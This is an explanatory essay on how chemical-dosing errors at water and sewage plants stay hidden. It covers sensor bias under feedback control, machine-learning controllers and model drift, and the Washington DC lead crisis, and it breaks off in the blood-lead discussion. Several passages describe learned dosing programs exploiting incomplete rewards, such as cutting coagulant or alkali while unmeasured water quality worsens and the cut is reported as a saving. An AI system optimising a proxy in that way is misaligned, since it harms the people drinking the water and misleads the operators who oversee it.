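A turbidity meter shines a beam into the water and measures the scattered light. An ageing lamp can lower the reading, while dirt on the glass can lower it by blocking light or raise it by scattering more. If the sample line blocks, particles may settle out and leave clear water in front of the detector. Field measurements of how fast these meters drift are scarce, so it is hard to give a typical rate. Looking at the data is not a reliable check, because "data from a nonresponsive sensor may look reasonable", according to slides from FRTR,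 a US government group concerned with cleaning up contaminated sites.

### Why the reading stays at the setpoint

At any moment,

reading = true value + bias

Most industrial feedback controllers use integral action, which means that they keep a running total of past errors and set the output from it:

feed rate = starting rate + K × running total of (setpoint − reading)

K is a fixed number that determines how strongly the controller responds. While the reading is above the setpoint, the total keeps falling and so does the feed rate. The feed rate can settle only when the reading equals the setpoint. Putting that into the first equation gives

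true value = setpoint − bias

The screen then shows a flat line at the target value, while the water itself is off target by the full sensor bias. Many controllers also react to the size of the current measured error, but that part of the response disappears once the error reaches zero, so the result is the same. This holds as long as the control loop is stable and the pump has not reached its upper or lower limit.

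While the bias is still growing, the controller lags slightly behind it, so the reading stays above the setpoint by the bias's growth rate divided by the speed at which the loop corrects errors. If the bias grows by 0.01 mg/L a day and the loop removes most of an error within a couple of hours, the gap is about 0.0004 mg/L, which is too small for an operator to notice.

Ait Ziane, Zasadzinski and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Free Detection and Accommodation of Sensor Faults For a PEM Electrolyzer*, report the same result for equipment that makes hydrogen. In their simulation, a sensor suddenly began to misreport the electric current by 2 amperes. The controller brought the measured current back to its target, which left the actual current off target.

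Samuelsson, Olsson and colleagues (2021), in *Sensor bias impact on efficient aeration control during diurnal load variations*, found the same effect in a detailed model of a Stockholm sewage works. Their controller adjusted the air supply to hold ammonium at 1 mg/L. When the ammonium sensor read 1 mg/L too high, the true target became zero. The plant could hardly reach that level, so the controller raised the oxygen setpoints to their upper limit when the load was high.

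The equation also applies to corrosion control. If a controller has a pH setpoint of 8.0 and its probe reads 0.4 too high, it will add too little alkali and hold the water at 7.6. The water could then dissolve more lead while the pH chart still shows 8.0.

Sensor errors do not always have such a direct effect. *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin* (Saad Saoud, 2026) simulated a building whose ventilation switched to a higher setting when carbon dioxide reached 1,000 parts per million. It compared a controller that used drifting sensors with one given the true values. Even with drift at eight times its normal level, the two controllers made different decisions only 7 per cent of the time, and air quality, energy use and comfort were almost the same.

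Two features of that simulation probably explain the result. The drift was random in both directions, so errors could partly cancel. The ventilation had only two settings, so an error mattered only when carbon dioxide was near the threshold. In chlorine dosing, by contrast, fouling tends to push the reading in one direction, and the controller adjusts the feed in response to even small errors.

### A 60-day example

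The plant described earlier treats 500,000 litres of water an hour with 15 per cent hypochlorite, and chlorine demand consumes 0.7 mg/L of the dose. A feedback controller now holds the chlorine residual at 1.0 mg/L, and the contact time is 30 minutes. The analyser begins to read high, by an additional 0.01 mg/L each day.

| Day | Reading (mg/L) | True residual (mg/L) | CT (mg·min/L) | Dose (mg/L) | Hypochlorite feed (L/h) |
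|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 30 | 1.7 | 5.7 |
| 20 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 24 | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| 40 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 18 | 1.3 | 4.3 |
| 60 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 12 | 1.1 | 3.7 |

CT, the chlorine concentration multiplied by the contact time, falls to the New South Wales minimum of 15 on day 50 and then drops below it. A low-chlorine alarm that uses the same analyser never sounds, because the reading never changes.

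Without feedback, the same fault would not affect the water. The dose would stay at 1.7 mg/L and the true residual at 1.0, while the reading climbed to 1.6. An operator would probably notice the rise and clean or recalibrate the sensor.

With feedback, the only sign of the error is the falling feed rate. The rate drops by 35 per cent in total, but by only about 0.03 litres an hour each day. It also rises and falls with the flow of water, usually by much more than that between night and day. To see the trend, someone would have to divide the feed rate by the flow and plot the result over several weeks.

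The plant's apparent chlorine demand, which is the dose minus the displayed residual, falls from 0.7 to 0.1 mg/L over the 60 days. Even then, the trend could have a harmless cause, because demand can fall in a similar way when a river carries less organic matter as winter approaches. In the example, the figures become impossible only after day 70, when apparent demand turns negative, which would mean that the water was producing chlorine.

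A second slow change could hide even the falling feed rate. If the hypochlorite decays to 13 per cent over the first 20 days, the pump has to deliver more solution for the same dose. The feed on day 20 is then 5.8 litres an hour instead of 5.0, slightly above its starting rate, although the true residual has already fallen by a fifth.

The 60-day figure assumes that nobody compares the analyser with a reliable hand test. Utilities that use online chlorine analysers to meet daily monitoring rules can follow the US EPA's method, *Residual Chlorine in Drinking Water Using an On-Line Chlorine Analyzer*, in which staff periodically check the analyser against grab samples and adjust it. Analog Devices' *Enhancing Reverse Osmosis Membrane Protection with Precise Ultralow Range Chlorine Measurement* gives the method's tolerance as 15 per cent. In the example, the analyser would fail that check from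 day 14, when the true residual is 0.86 mg/L.

An error could therefore last 60 days only if staff missed the checks or the hand test had a similar fault. A smaller bias could last much longer. An analyser that always read 1.0 when the true value was 0.88 would pass every check, and CT would be 26 instead of 30.

The drift rate in the example is assumed. At Compton Durville the error grew much faster, at about 10 per cent per cycle, but in the direction of overdosing and with frequent recalibration. Oxygen sensors in sewage offer another rough comparison, though sewage is much dirtier than the water in a chlorine contact tank. Samuelsson and colleagues cite earlier tests in which an electrochemical sensor read about 1 mg/L low after a month without manual cleaning, and an optical sensor read high by a similar amount after 14 days. The tests show that two instruments measuring the same thing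 can drift in opposite directions.

### What a learned controller adds

The derivation does not depend on machine learning, and the controller at Compton Durville was an ordinary feedback loop. Machine learning can still change how large the hidden error becomes, which processes it affects and how the result looks to staff.

Averaging several sensors can make the error smaller. Suppose a controller with a target of 1.0 mg/L averages three chlorine analysers, and one of them reads 0.6 mg/L too high. The average is only 0.2 mg/L too high, so the controller holds the true residual at 0.8 mg/L, instead of the 0.4 mg/L that would result from using the faulty analyser alone. The smaller error may take longer to notice, however, and averaging doesn't help if all three analysers drift together.

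Smoother adjustment makes little difference for chlorine, because a conventional loop already adjusts the feed almost continuously. It matters more for coagulation, where it replaces a few manual corrections that an operator might have questioned. Smoothing the sensor data does not help, because it removes random noise but not slow drift. In Saad Saoud's simulation, 2.59 per cent of decisions at normal drift differed from the ideal controller's. Using the median of the last three readings raised that share to 6.31 per cent, with no meaningful benefit.

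The reward that a learned controller uses to measure its own performance may be a bigger concern. *Improving Water Treatment Using Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2022) describes work on a pilot plant in Drayton Valley, the town where RL Core's software now doses coagulant. Liu calculated the reward from sensor readings that included turbidity and organic carbon in the filtered water, and found that noise in those sensors passed into the reward. Random noise slows learning but tends to average out as the software collects more data, while a bias does not.

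The effect depends on the kind of bias. Take the earlier example of a reward for coagulant dosing:

reward = −(weight × turbidity reading) − (price × dose)

If the meter adds the same amount to every reading, every dose's score falls by the same amount, so the best dose doesn't change. But if the meter loses sensitivity and shows only 64 per cent of the true turbidity, the penalty for cloudy water shrinks while the cost of coagulant stays the same.

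Suppose that turbidity is inversely proportional to the dose over the normal range, and that with an accurate meter the best dose is 20 mg/L, which gives 0.08 NTU. The best dose according to the formula is proportional to the square root of the meter's sensitivity, so if a faulty meter shows only 64 per cent of the true turbidity, that dose falls by a factor of 0.8 to 16 mg/L. The true turbidity rises to 0.10 NTU, but the meter shows 0.064. Staff would see 20 per cent less coagulant being used and a lower turbidity reading, although the water had become 25 per cent cloudier. These numbers are invented, and a reward with a strict turbidity limit would behave differently.

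Such a result would be easy to report as a saving. In the chlorine example, the accounts would show 35 per cent less hypochlorite at the same displayed residual. A bias in the other direction raises costs, which gives someone a reason to investigate that underdosing does not provide. In the Stockholm model, the ammonium sensor's bias reduced the energy efficiency of treatment by about 25 per cent, more than this type of control was expected to gain over fixed setpoints. Samuelsson and colleagues calculate that a year of this loss would cost as much as employing eight instrument technicians.

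Low chemical use is not in itself evidence of a fault. In five runs, an early version of Liu's controller learned to reduce the coagulant dose to zero. Liu considers this the best setting for that plant in winter, and that may well be right, since the winter water is clear and the plant has a membrane filter. The published accounts of K-water's and RL Core's systems describe no case in which a drifting sensor produced a false saving, so the concern is based on arithmetic and simulations for now.

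### When several sensors expose the faulty one

A learned system may also be better able than a conventional loop to reveal the problem. If the river's temperature, organic matter and flow have not changed, its chlorine demand should not have changed much either. A model fitted to past data could predict from those measurements that the plant in the example still needs a dose of 1.7 mg/L on day 60, when the controller is feeding 1.1 mg/L. A conventional loop has no prediction to compare with its output, so it would not detect the discrepancy.

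Ait Ziane and colleagues used a similar idea in their simulation. Their method estimated the sensor fault from the controller's output and corrected for it, which brought the actual current back to its target. This worked because they knew the supply voltage, and therefore how much output a given current should require. Chlorine demand is much less predictable, so a moderate mismatch at a waterworks could come from either a faulty sensor or a change in the river.

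Researchers have tested this kind of comparison on sewage plants. *Data Driven Detection of Different Dissolved Oxygen Sensor Faults for Improving Operation* (2023) applied principal component analysis to sensor faults that included bias and drift. This method learns how readings normally vary together and flags departures from that pattern. Samuelsson reports in *Sensor Fault Detection and Process Monitoring in Water Resource Recovery Facilities* that experiments with fault detection revealed many previously unnoticed sensor and process disturbances.

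One project can also combine fault detection with chemical savings. The National Alliance for Water Innovation's *Data-Driven Fault Detection and Process Control for Potable Reuse with Reverse Osmosis* describes a three-year US project, begun in 2022, to purify wastewater for drinking. The project aimed to use machine learning to reduce chemical use and to detect declining water quality before it endangered anyone. The brief sets targets of 10 per cent energy savings, 20 per cent cost savings or 50 per cent better reliability, so a method could qualify on cost without making the plant more reliable.

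In the pH experiment, Ohmura and colleagues found that commercial sensors began to drift as soon as they entered the water. Detection methods are usually trained on data from a period when the sensors are assumed to be accurate, so a model trained on these readings could accept some of the bias as normal. Sensors of the same type also drifted together, so by the time any pair disagreed by 0.1 pH units, a common threshold for recalibration, both were already wrong by more than that.

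A second identical probe would therefore have given little warning. Comparing probes of different types worked better. One type drifted about three times as fast as another, so the gap between their readings widened steadily and provided a good estimate of how far each had drifted from the true value.

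## How a learned model drifts into a wrong dose

A learned controller can set a wrong dose even when every sensor reads correctly. Its model may have learned operators' mistakes, or the river may have changed since the training data was collected. The formula it optimises may leave out something that matters. Retraining can keep the model up to date, but it can also make a wrong dose look normal.

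### Copying the operators' doses

Many published models are trained to predict the dose that operators gave, as if it were the right one. In *Modeling Coagulant Dosage in Water Treatment Plant*, Fouchal, Merabet and colleagues tested nine deep learning models on 1,345 daily samples from an Algerian plant. The models used seven measurements of the raw water to predict the dose of aluminium sulphate. A model like this learns what operators usually did with similar water, whether or not they were right.

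Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) write in *A precise dosing system based on a coagulation reaction model* that most machine-learning approaches to coagulant dosing learn from human judgement, and that operators differ from one another and often overestimate the dose to be sure of meeting standards. Fitting a model averages out some of the differences between operators but keeps any habit they share. Suppose a certain kind of water needs 18 mg/L and three shifts dose it at 19, 21 and 23 mg/L. A model fitted to those records will recommend about 21 mg/L, which is 17 per cent too much.

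However, this model's average error against the recorded doses is only about 6 per cent. Published error figures can therefore be misleading. *Successful prediction for coagulant dosage and effluent turbidity* (2023) gives average errors of 2.38 to 5.73 per cent for its predicted doses. If errors like these are calculated against the doses the plant actually used, they measure how closely the model matches the staff's choices.

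Operators also adjust doses late, and a model can learn the same delay. At the Canadian drinking-water plant studied in *GVFs in the Real World* (Janjua, Shah and colleagues, 2023), the chemical dosing rate typically changes no more than once a day, while the sensors report every second. After a storm, the records may show hours of muddy water treated with a dose chosen for clear water. A model fitted to those records could learn to respond too weakly to turbidity and underdose at the start of the next storm.

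Training a model on what different doses do to the water can avoid this. Huang and colleagues did so with jar tests, and their system used 33.7 per cent less coagulant in on-site evaluations. If the smaller dose was sufficient, the previous one had been about 50 per cent too high, and a model that imitated the operators would have repeated the excess.

Jakovljevic, Charlin and Barbeau (2024), in *Applying recurrent neural networks and blocked cross-validation*, predicted the turbidity of the settled water instead of the dose. They argue that a model of the best dose "cannot be developed from historical data alone", because nobody knows whether the recorded doses were the best ones. They also warn that their own model isn't causal.

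That warning matters if software uses such a model to choose doses. Suppose operators add 20 mg/L on clear days, when the settled water measures 0.5 NTU, and 40 mg/L on muddy days, when it measures 1.0 NTU. In the records, higher doses are paired with cloudier water. Unless the model has a good measure of how muddy the river was, it may predict that cutting the dose will make the water clearer.

### When the river changes

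Model drift is a loss of accuracy as conditions move away from the training data. Sometimes the change is visible in the inputs, as when a flood brings muddier water than any on record. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Dosing Optimization* (2026), a study of a sewage works in northern China, notes that tree-based models cannot predict values beyond those in their training data. A random forest fitted to past doses can therefore never recommend more than the largest dose on record, however muddy the river gets. A neural network can recommend a higher dose, but it has no training data from such conditions to keep that dose realistic.

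It is harder to notice a change in something the model doesn't measure. The Laval plant in Québec, where Jakovljevic and colleagues worked, has no continuous sensor for the dissolved organic carbon in its raw water. The researchers left it out of their model, reasoning that it is fairly stable there, with an average of 6.2 mg/L and a standard deviation of 0.7. Imagine a similar plant where the right dose happens to be

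dose = 10 + 3 × organic carbon + 0.2 × turbidity

While organic carbon stays at 6.2, a model that uses only turbidity will learn the formula 28.6 + 0.2 × turbidity, which gives the right dose. If a wildfire or an algal bloom then raises organic carbon to 8.2, water with a turbidity of 10 NTU needs 36.6 mg/L, but the model still gives it 30.6, which is 16 per cent too little. The model's only input, turbidity, still looks normal. A new supplier's coagulant with 5 per cent less active metal would also weaken every dose by 5 per cent, even if the river stayed the same.

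Tests on later data give some idea of how quickly models lose accuracy. Jakovljevic and colleagues trained models on minute-by-minute records from July 2017 to July 2020, then tested them on a year of data starting in September 2020. The best model predicted settled turbidity 15 minutes ahead with an average error of 0.044 NTU, which the researchers consider probably good enough for a real plant.

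This is fairly encouraging, but the later year was calm. During training, some models made especially large errors on the period containing the spring floods of 2019. The models also received the last 30 minutes of settled turbidity as an input, so much of their accuracy may have come from continuing the recent trend. That would help little in judging a dose whose effects take longer to appear.

The same study found that the usual way of testing makes models look better than they are. Many researchers shuffle their records before setting some aside for testing, so a model may be trained on records from 10:00 and 10:02 and tested on one from 10:01. One type of network had errors of 0.035 to 0.040 NTU when tested this way, but none of these networks had an error below 0.044 NTU on the later year. Zhang, Taylor and colleagues found the same pattern in *Enhancing coagulation prediction in water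 treatment*, which compared 14 models on three years of data from a Texas plant. Measured accuracy was higher with random splits than with splits by date.

Janjua and colleagues compared a model that stopped learning after training with one that continued. They trained both on data from 1 to 23 November, used the following week to choose settings and tested both on the first week of December. Both predicted water temperature and membrane pressure poorly at first, but only the model that kept learning came to match the measurements. In an easier test, a model that stopped learning after four days of data predicted the next 24 hours well.

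Coblin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL*, looked further ahead at a membrane-filtration pilot in Drayton Valley. Prediction programs that updated themselves very slowly performed well on data from April 2023, but the slowest ones did noticeably worse on data from July. Both this study and Janjua's measured predictions, not doses. None of these tests involved moving a model to a different plant, where the water and the tanks would also differ.

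### What the reward leaves out

Reinforcement learning doesn't have to copy operators, because the program looks for the doses that earn the highest reward. Álvarez Díez, Pena Rois and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement learning-based DSS for coagulant and disinfectant dosage selection*, apply it to both chemicals. The result then depends on what the reward includes. A simple reward for coagulant dosing is

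reward = −(1 × dose) − (20 × settled turbidity)

where 1 represents the price of the coagulant and 20 the importance of clear water. The table applies it to an invented river. Turbidity levels off as the dose rises, while organic carbon keeps falling.

| Dose (mg/L) | Settled turbidity (NTU) | Organic carbon left (mg/L) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.20 | 3.2 | −44 |
| 25 | 0.80 | 2.9 | −41 |
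| 30 | 0.70 | 2.6 | −44 |
| 35 | 0.65 | 2.3 | −48 |
| 40 | 0.62 | 2.1 | −52.4 |

If operators had been using 35 mg/L, the program would reduce the dose to 25 mg/L. The plant would use 29 per cent less coagulant, and the settled water's turbidity would stay below 1 NTU, but the water would contain 26 per cent more organic carbon. Disinfection by-products would probably increase, and the chlorine residual would fall unless the plant added more chlorine.

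Giving turbidity a greater weight only partly solves the problem. With a weight of 60 instead of 20, the best dose is 30 mg/L, which still leaves more organic carbon than before. Adding a penalty for organic carbon helps only if the penalty is large enough. At 5 points per mg/L, the best dose remains 25 mg/L, and at 20 points it returns to 35 mg/L. The plant must be able to measure organic carbon in the treated water before it can add such a penalty.

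Corrosion control is more vulnerable. Suppose the program also sets the alkali dose, and the reward counts the cost of alkali but not the pH of the finished water. Every reduction in alkali then improves the reward, as long as turbidity doesn't rise. The program will cut the dose to the lowest value its guardrails allow, and the water may start to dissolve lead. Giving turbidity a large weight in the reward could also lead the program to add more coagulant, which makes the water more acidic and therefore more corrosive.

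A theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) describes this outcome in general terms. If an objective rewards only some of the things people care about, and optimisation settles on a final answer, the things the objective leaves out end up at their minimum. The alkali example fits this closely. In the coagulant example, organic carbon is partly protected because removing turbidity also removes some carbon.

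Including a goal in the objective doesn't guarantee that the system will protect it. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) gives the example of restaurant kitchen software trained to value both the number of meals and customers' satisfaction. With some weightings, the best solution sacrifices satisfaction completely.

The Chinese sewage study shows how much designers have to decide when they write a realistic reward. It starts from

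100 − 1.5 × COD − 2 × nitrogen − 3 × phosphorus − 1 × suspended solids − 10 × polymer dose − 5 × iron dose

where COD (chemical oxygen demand) is a measure of organic pollution. Bonuses and penalties follow, including 10 points if the program adds some iron and phosphorus stays below 0.25 mg/L. The bonus is supposed to discourage doses close to zero, but as written, any iron dose above zero qualifies once phosphorus is low enough.

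*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Dosing Optimization* trained three dosing programs on a model of the plant, then scored them on the same model. All three scored 69 to 70 points, against 61 for a conventional controller, and two of them settled on low doses. The paper built the model from 227 records, roughly one a day, and in cross-validation the model explained on average about a third of the variation in the treated water. The low doses may be right, but scores from a model this weak aren't enough to show it.

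### Retraining on the controller's own doses

Jakovljevic and colleagues recommend regular retraining to keep up with a changing river. *Data-Driven Open-Loop Simulation for Digital-Twin Operator Decision Support in Wastewater Treatment* (2026) reports retraining a model of a sewage works on two years of data in only 6.5 minutes. The difficulty is that once a controller is running, its own decisions produce the new training data.

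The effect is clearest in a model trained to predict the recorded dose. Suppose a change of coagulant supplier makes every dose 4 per cent too weak. When the plant retrains its model on the past year, the training data treats the weak doses as correct. A comparison of predicted and recorded doses will show almost no error, because the controller chose both. If a plant trains on the latest three years of data, its training set will contain no doses chosen by a person after three years of automatic control.

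A model that predicts turbidity avoids this circularity, but it still needs data on different doses in similar water. The uncertainty in the estimated effect of a dose is inversely proportional to the standard deviation of the doses. If that was 4 mg/L for operators' doses in similar water and is 0.5 mg/L for the controller's, the same number of readings gives an estimate eight times as uncertain. The plant would need 64 times as many readings to get an equally certain estimate.

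Jakovljevic and colleagues added the polymer dose to their models of the Laval data and found no significant improvement, although polymer is critical to that plant's process. They think this is probably because the dose was already well optimised and hardly varied, so the models could learn very little from it. Coagulant dose data from a successful controller would be similarly uninformative.

In the extreme case, the dose follows a fixed rule such as 20 + 0.5 × turbidity. No amount of data can separate the effect of the dose from the effect of turbidity, because the two always change together. *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2022) states the general result that linear regression can identify only some combinations of a model's parameters when the inputs have too little independent variation.

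The controller may work well even while parts of its model are wrong. *Composite Learning Adaptive Control under Non-Persistent Partial Excitation* (2024) proves that, for one class of self-adjusting controllers, errors in the parts of the model that the data never exercise stay unchanged and do not affect control performance. Those errors matter when conditions change and the controller begins to rely on those parts. Good results in ordinary weather are therefore weak evidence that the controller will set the right dose in a flood.

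A plant can restore some of the missing information by deliberately varying the dose slightly, within safe limits, or by including fresh jar test results in the training data. Operators' overrides would also help because they are among the few doses that depart from the controller's rule, but RLCore's software doesn't learn directly from them.

### What feedback can correct

When a dosing error affects a quantity that the plant measures accurately, feedback from the treated water will usually correct it, whatever its cause. For example, if the model gradually underdoses and turbidity rises above its setpoint, a feedback controller will add coagulant. A dead time of a few hours makes little difference to an error that grows over weeks.

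Dead time matters much more in a storm. Diakubama (2023), in *Machine Learning in Water Coagulation Optimization*, cites long detention times, the hours water spends in the tanks, as a reason plants struggle to react to changes. If a storm raises the required dose by 1 mg/L every hour and the sensor detects the effect after three hours, feedback alone will leave the dose about 3 mg/L too low. Some effects take far longer. Janjua and colleagues report that dosing changes the pressure on the membrane within 30 minutes, while overdosing can take months to damage the filter.

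Liu's 2016 thesis on coagulant control proposes a model that estimates outlet turbidity from other measurements. The controller could use this estimate before the treated water reaches the outlet. The model performed well within its main working range, but unfamiliar water could make both the dose and the estimate wrong.

Feedback also can't correct quantities that nobody measures continuously. In the coagulant table, the dose of 25 mg/L leaves the water at 0.80 NTU. A controller with a turbidity limit of 1 NTU would make no correction, despite the extra organic carbon. If engineers chose a setpoint of 0.80 NTU because it appeared to be the cheapest acceptable value, feedback would hold the plant at the lower dose. Changes in by-products and dissolved lead also take longer to detect, since laboratories usually measure them in occasional samples.

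### Safeguards inside the model

A model can estimate how uncertain its own answer is. A common method is to train several models on different parts of the data and compare their predictions, which tend to differ when the water is unfamiliar. Zhang and colleagues score how closely incoming water matches past conditions and use that score to choose among three algorithms. A plant could also request a jar test when the score is low.

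These methods work when the change is visible in the inputs, but in the wildfire example it isn't. Turbidity is at an ordinary level, so the similarity score would be high. The models would all predict roughly 30.6 mg/L because none was trained on data in which organic carbon varied. The narrow uncertainty range would give operators false confidence in a dose that was 16 per cent too low.

Designers can also build known requirements and chemistry into a model. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge embedding and interpretable machine learning optimize comprehensive benefits for water treatment*, added limits on water quality, energy use and cost to a coagulation model. They report, from experiments and simulation, that the model can reduce turbidity by 16.36 per cent and dosing costs by 9.64 per cent. Saving chemicals evidently doesn't have to make the water cloudier, though this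 result doesn't cover by-products or corrosion.

Known chemistry can also be used to estimate some quantities that a plant doesn't measure. Each milligram of the coagulant alum uses up roughly half a milligram of alkalinity, the water's capacity to neutralise acid. Software can use this ratio to estimate how much a higher alum dose will acidify the water, without learning the effect from data.

A constraint is useful only if the dose can affect it. The Chinese reward deducts 10 points whenever the incoming sewage has too little organic matter for its nitrogen, which limits the bacteria that remove nitrogen. No chemical dose can change the incoming sewage, so this deduction lowers the score without guiding the program towards a better dose.

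Testing a controller offline means running it on recorded or simulated data before it controls the plant. The records should stay in date order, and the test period should include a flood or another difficult event. But old records can't show what would have happened at a dose nobody tried. Janjua and colleagues mention a building-cooling project that avoided training on operators' logs for this reason.

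A simulator can test new doses if it is realistic. Coblin and colleagues built several from the Drayton Valley data. Two neural-network simulators tended to break down after 50 to 100 steps. Versions that stitched together recorded sequences produced realistic membrane pressures for 30,000 steps, or about eight hours at one reading a second. These were less accurate for other sensors and couldn't reliably reproduce the conditions of a particular month. They also simulated the plant without any dosing decisions by the program, so they don't yet show how a new dose would affect it.

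The 2026 sewage simulator lets operators compare possible control actions and gives an uncertainty range for each prediction. Its published description presents it as an advisory tool to use before anyone considers automatic control. A full run covers 1,000 steps, or roughly 16 to 20 hours of plant time. That may be long enough to reveal a dose that causes trouble by the next morning, but not one that slowly damages a filter.

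Jakovljevic and colleagues suggest using a pilot plant, a small working copy that doesn't supply the public. Researchers could deliberately give it bad doses and difficult water, which would provide the variation that ordinary records lack. They could also run it on a model's doses and on jar-test doses under the same conditions and compare the treated water. Jakovljevic and colleagues caution that a model trained on pilot-plant data may not work correctly in the full-sized plant.

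## How a dosing error spreads and why the harm shows late

A wrong dose that gets past the model and the sensors takes time to reach people because the water first passes through tanks and pipes. For some chemicals, the harm then depends on slow changes in pipe deposits or in people's bodies. After that, a doctor has to recognise the illness and someone has to connect it with the water.

### Storage and pipes

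A large reservoir can delay a change in the water by weeks. Newark, New Jersey, has two water supplies, and the City of Newark's *Wanaque Gradient Corrosion Control Review* (2019) describes an open reservoir on one of them that holds about 2.6 million cubic metres. Roughly 200,000 cubic metres flow in each day, so a full reservoir holds about 13 days' supply. If the water mixes completely, the share of a sudden change that has reached the outlet after t days is

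share = 1 − e^(−t/13)

which gives 63 per cent after 13 days and 90 per cent after 30. A sudden error at the plant would look like a gradual one at the tap.

Chlorine also decays as the water travels through the pipes. *Data-driven strategic sensor placement for detecting disinfection by-products in water distribution networks* (Magklis and Kamilaris, 2025) gives the usual equation. In its simplest form, the chlorine concentration after t days is the starting concentration multiplied by e^(−kt), where k depends on the water and the pipes.

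In the earlier 60-day example, the true residual at the plant fell unnoticed from 1.0 to 0.4 mg/L. If k is 0.5 per day, that drop shortens the time the water stays above 0.2 mg/L from 3.2 days of travel to 1.4. Homes between 1.4 and 3.2 days of travel from the plant therefore fall below 0.2 mg/L, while a grab sample from a tap near the plant could still look acceptable.

### Days, months or years

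Germs that survive weak disinfection usually make people ill within days or a couple of weeks. A large outbreak draws attention to the water, as Milwaukee's did in 1993. A slow dosing error might cause only a few extra cases of stomach upset a week, seen by many different doctors, and those would be much harder to notice.

Lead builds up in the body over weeks and months, usually without symptoms a parent would recognise. *Experiences and Observations from the 2001-2004 "DC Lead Crisis"* (Edwards, 2010) cites a 1983 study of infants who drank formula containing lead. When the formula contained 70 micrograms per litre (µg/L), their blood lead rose by 8.3 micrograms per decilitre (µg/dL). It passed 10 µg/dL, then the CDC's level of concern, after about a month. When the formula contained 10 µg/L, their blood lead rose by only 1.1 µg/dL.

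Harm from disinfection by-products can take many years to appear. Magklis and Kamilaris cite weak but consistent evidence linking long-term exposure to chlorinated water with cancers of the bladder, colon and rectum. No doctor could trace one patient's cancer to a year of slightly wrong dosing, so the only practical warning comes from measuring the by-products. According to Magklis and Kamilaris, operators typically sample at the water depots, perhaps monthly, although by-products keep forming in the pipes downstream.

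They also list published formulas for predicting by-products. In one of these, the concentration of trihalomethanes is proportional to

(organic carbon)^1.098 × (chlorine)^0.152 × (pH)^1.601 × (time)^0.263

with further terms for temperature and bromide. In the earlier coagulant example, cutting the dose from 35 to 25 mg/L left 26 per cent more organic carbon in the water. By this formula, that would produce about 29 per cent more trihalomethanes.

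Suppose this raises by-products from 65 to 84 µg/L. The US limit is a running annual average of 80 µg/L, according to the US EPA's *Changes in Lead Levels during Annual Switch to Free Chlorine*. With one sample a quarter, the average would rise to 70, 75, 79 and then 84, passing the limit nine months after the first high sample. An operator looking at individual results might see the jump sooner, but by-products normally peak in the warmest months, so a single high result could just be seasonal.

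### Washington after the change to chloramine

Cases from three American cities show how long a harmful change in water chemistry can go unrecognised. All three involved lead, and people, not AI, made the treatment decisions.

Water usually contains almost no lead when it leaves the plant. It picks up lead from solder, taps and, above all, the lead service pipes that connect older houses to the main. A mineral scale normally coats the inside of these pipes, and its composition largely determines how much lead dissolves. In the United States, utilities test water that has stood in household plumbing for at least six hours, and they must take action if more than a tenth of the samples exceed 15 µg/L.

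In Washington, DC, the Army Corps of Engineers treats the water, and a separate utility, then called WASA, delivered it. In the mid-1990s the Corps raised free chlorine to 2.2 to 3.2 mg/L to control bacteria in the pipes. The US EPA's *Elevated Lead in D.C. Drinking Water* (2007) concludes that this probably converted much of the scale to lead dioxide, which dissolves very little. The city met the lead standard through the late 1990s, even though the water's pH sometimes fell to around 7, normally too low for good corrosion control.

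On 1 November 2000 the Corps replaced free chlorine with chloramine, a compound of chlorine and ammonia. The change cut by-products by an estimated 47 per cent. But chloramine is a weaker oxidant, and lead dioxide needs a strong one to remain stable. The scale gradually changed to other lead compounds, which dissolve more easily, especially at low pH. EPA had also approved a lower minimum pH, starting in July 2000. In February 2000, after years of good results, EPA had let WASA cut its lead testing to 50 homes once a year.

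The table gives WASA's results. EPA's contractor later recalculated some of them, with small differences.

| Sampling period | Samples | 90th percentile of lead (µg/L) |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 1999 | 55 | 12 |
| July 2000–June 2001, as first reported | 50 | 8 |
| July 2000–June 2001, as revised in 2004 | 52 | 36 |
| July 2001–June 2002 | 53 | 75 |
| January–June 2003 | 104 | 40 |
| July–December 2003 | 108 | 63 |
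| January–June 2004 | 108 | 59 |
| July–December 2004 | 130 | 59 |

The two figures for 2000–2001 show that a few homes can determine whether a city meets the standard. With 50 samples, up to five may exceed 15 µg/L without breaching it. WASA's original figures imply that four did, and the revised ones imply nine. *Out of Plumb* (Renner, 2009) reports that a WASA-commissioned investigation found that staff had left out five samples with high lead. The low reported result also kept the city on the reduced testing schedule for another year.

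WASA's report on the following year's samples reached EPA on 26 August 2002, according to EPA's *Appendix A IOCCT Designation Letter* (2004). Wider testing in the summer of 2003 found high lead in more than 4,000 homes. The public learned of this from the *Washington Post* on 31 January 2004, 39 months after the switch.

It took even longer to establish the cause. That spring the Corps returned to free chlorine for five weeks, as it did every year, and WASA took repeated samples at seven homes with lead pipes. In the two homes that EPA describes, lead levels were up to ten times lower during those weeks. On 20 May 2004 WASA (2004) announced that chloramine might be the main cause. EPA cautioned against drawing firm conclusions from so few homes and against just going back to chlorine, which would have raised by-products again.

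According to EPA, the Corps instead began adding orthophosphate, which forms a protective layer in lead pipes, to the whole system on 23 August 2004. *District of Columbia's Drinking Water* (2005), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, cites expert opinion that lead levels can take six months to start falling and a year or more to drop below the standard.

Chemistry accounts for only part of the delay before the public found out. The revised figures put lead far above the standard by June 2001, eight months after the switch. Another 31 months then passed while agencies sampled, reported and disagreed about what to tell people. Edwards, a Virginia Tech engineer who became one of the agencies' main critics, alleges that WASA concealed the problem and that EPA's regional office knew of it by August 2001. Guidotti, Calhoun and colleagues (2007), in *Elevated Lead in Drinking Water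 in Washington, DC, 2003–2004*, give a milder account, in which officials failed to recognise a small early rise as a warning. (They date the switch to November 2002, but EPA's date fits the lead results much better.)

### What the lead did to children's blood

The dispute over health effects lasted longer. In March 2004 the CDC reported that it had tested 201 residents of the homes with the most lead, where the water contained more than 300 µg/L, and that none had a blood lead level above 10 µg/dL. Officials repeated this as good news.

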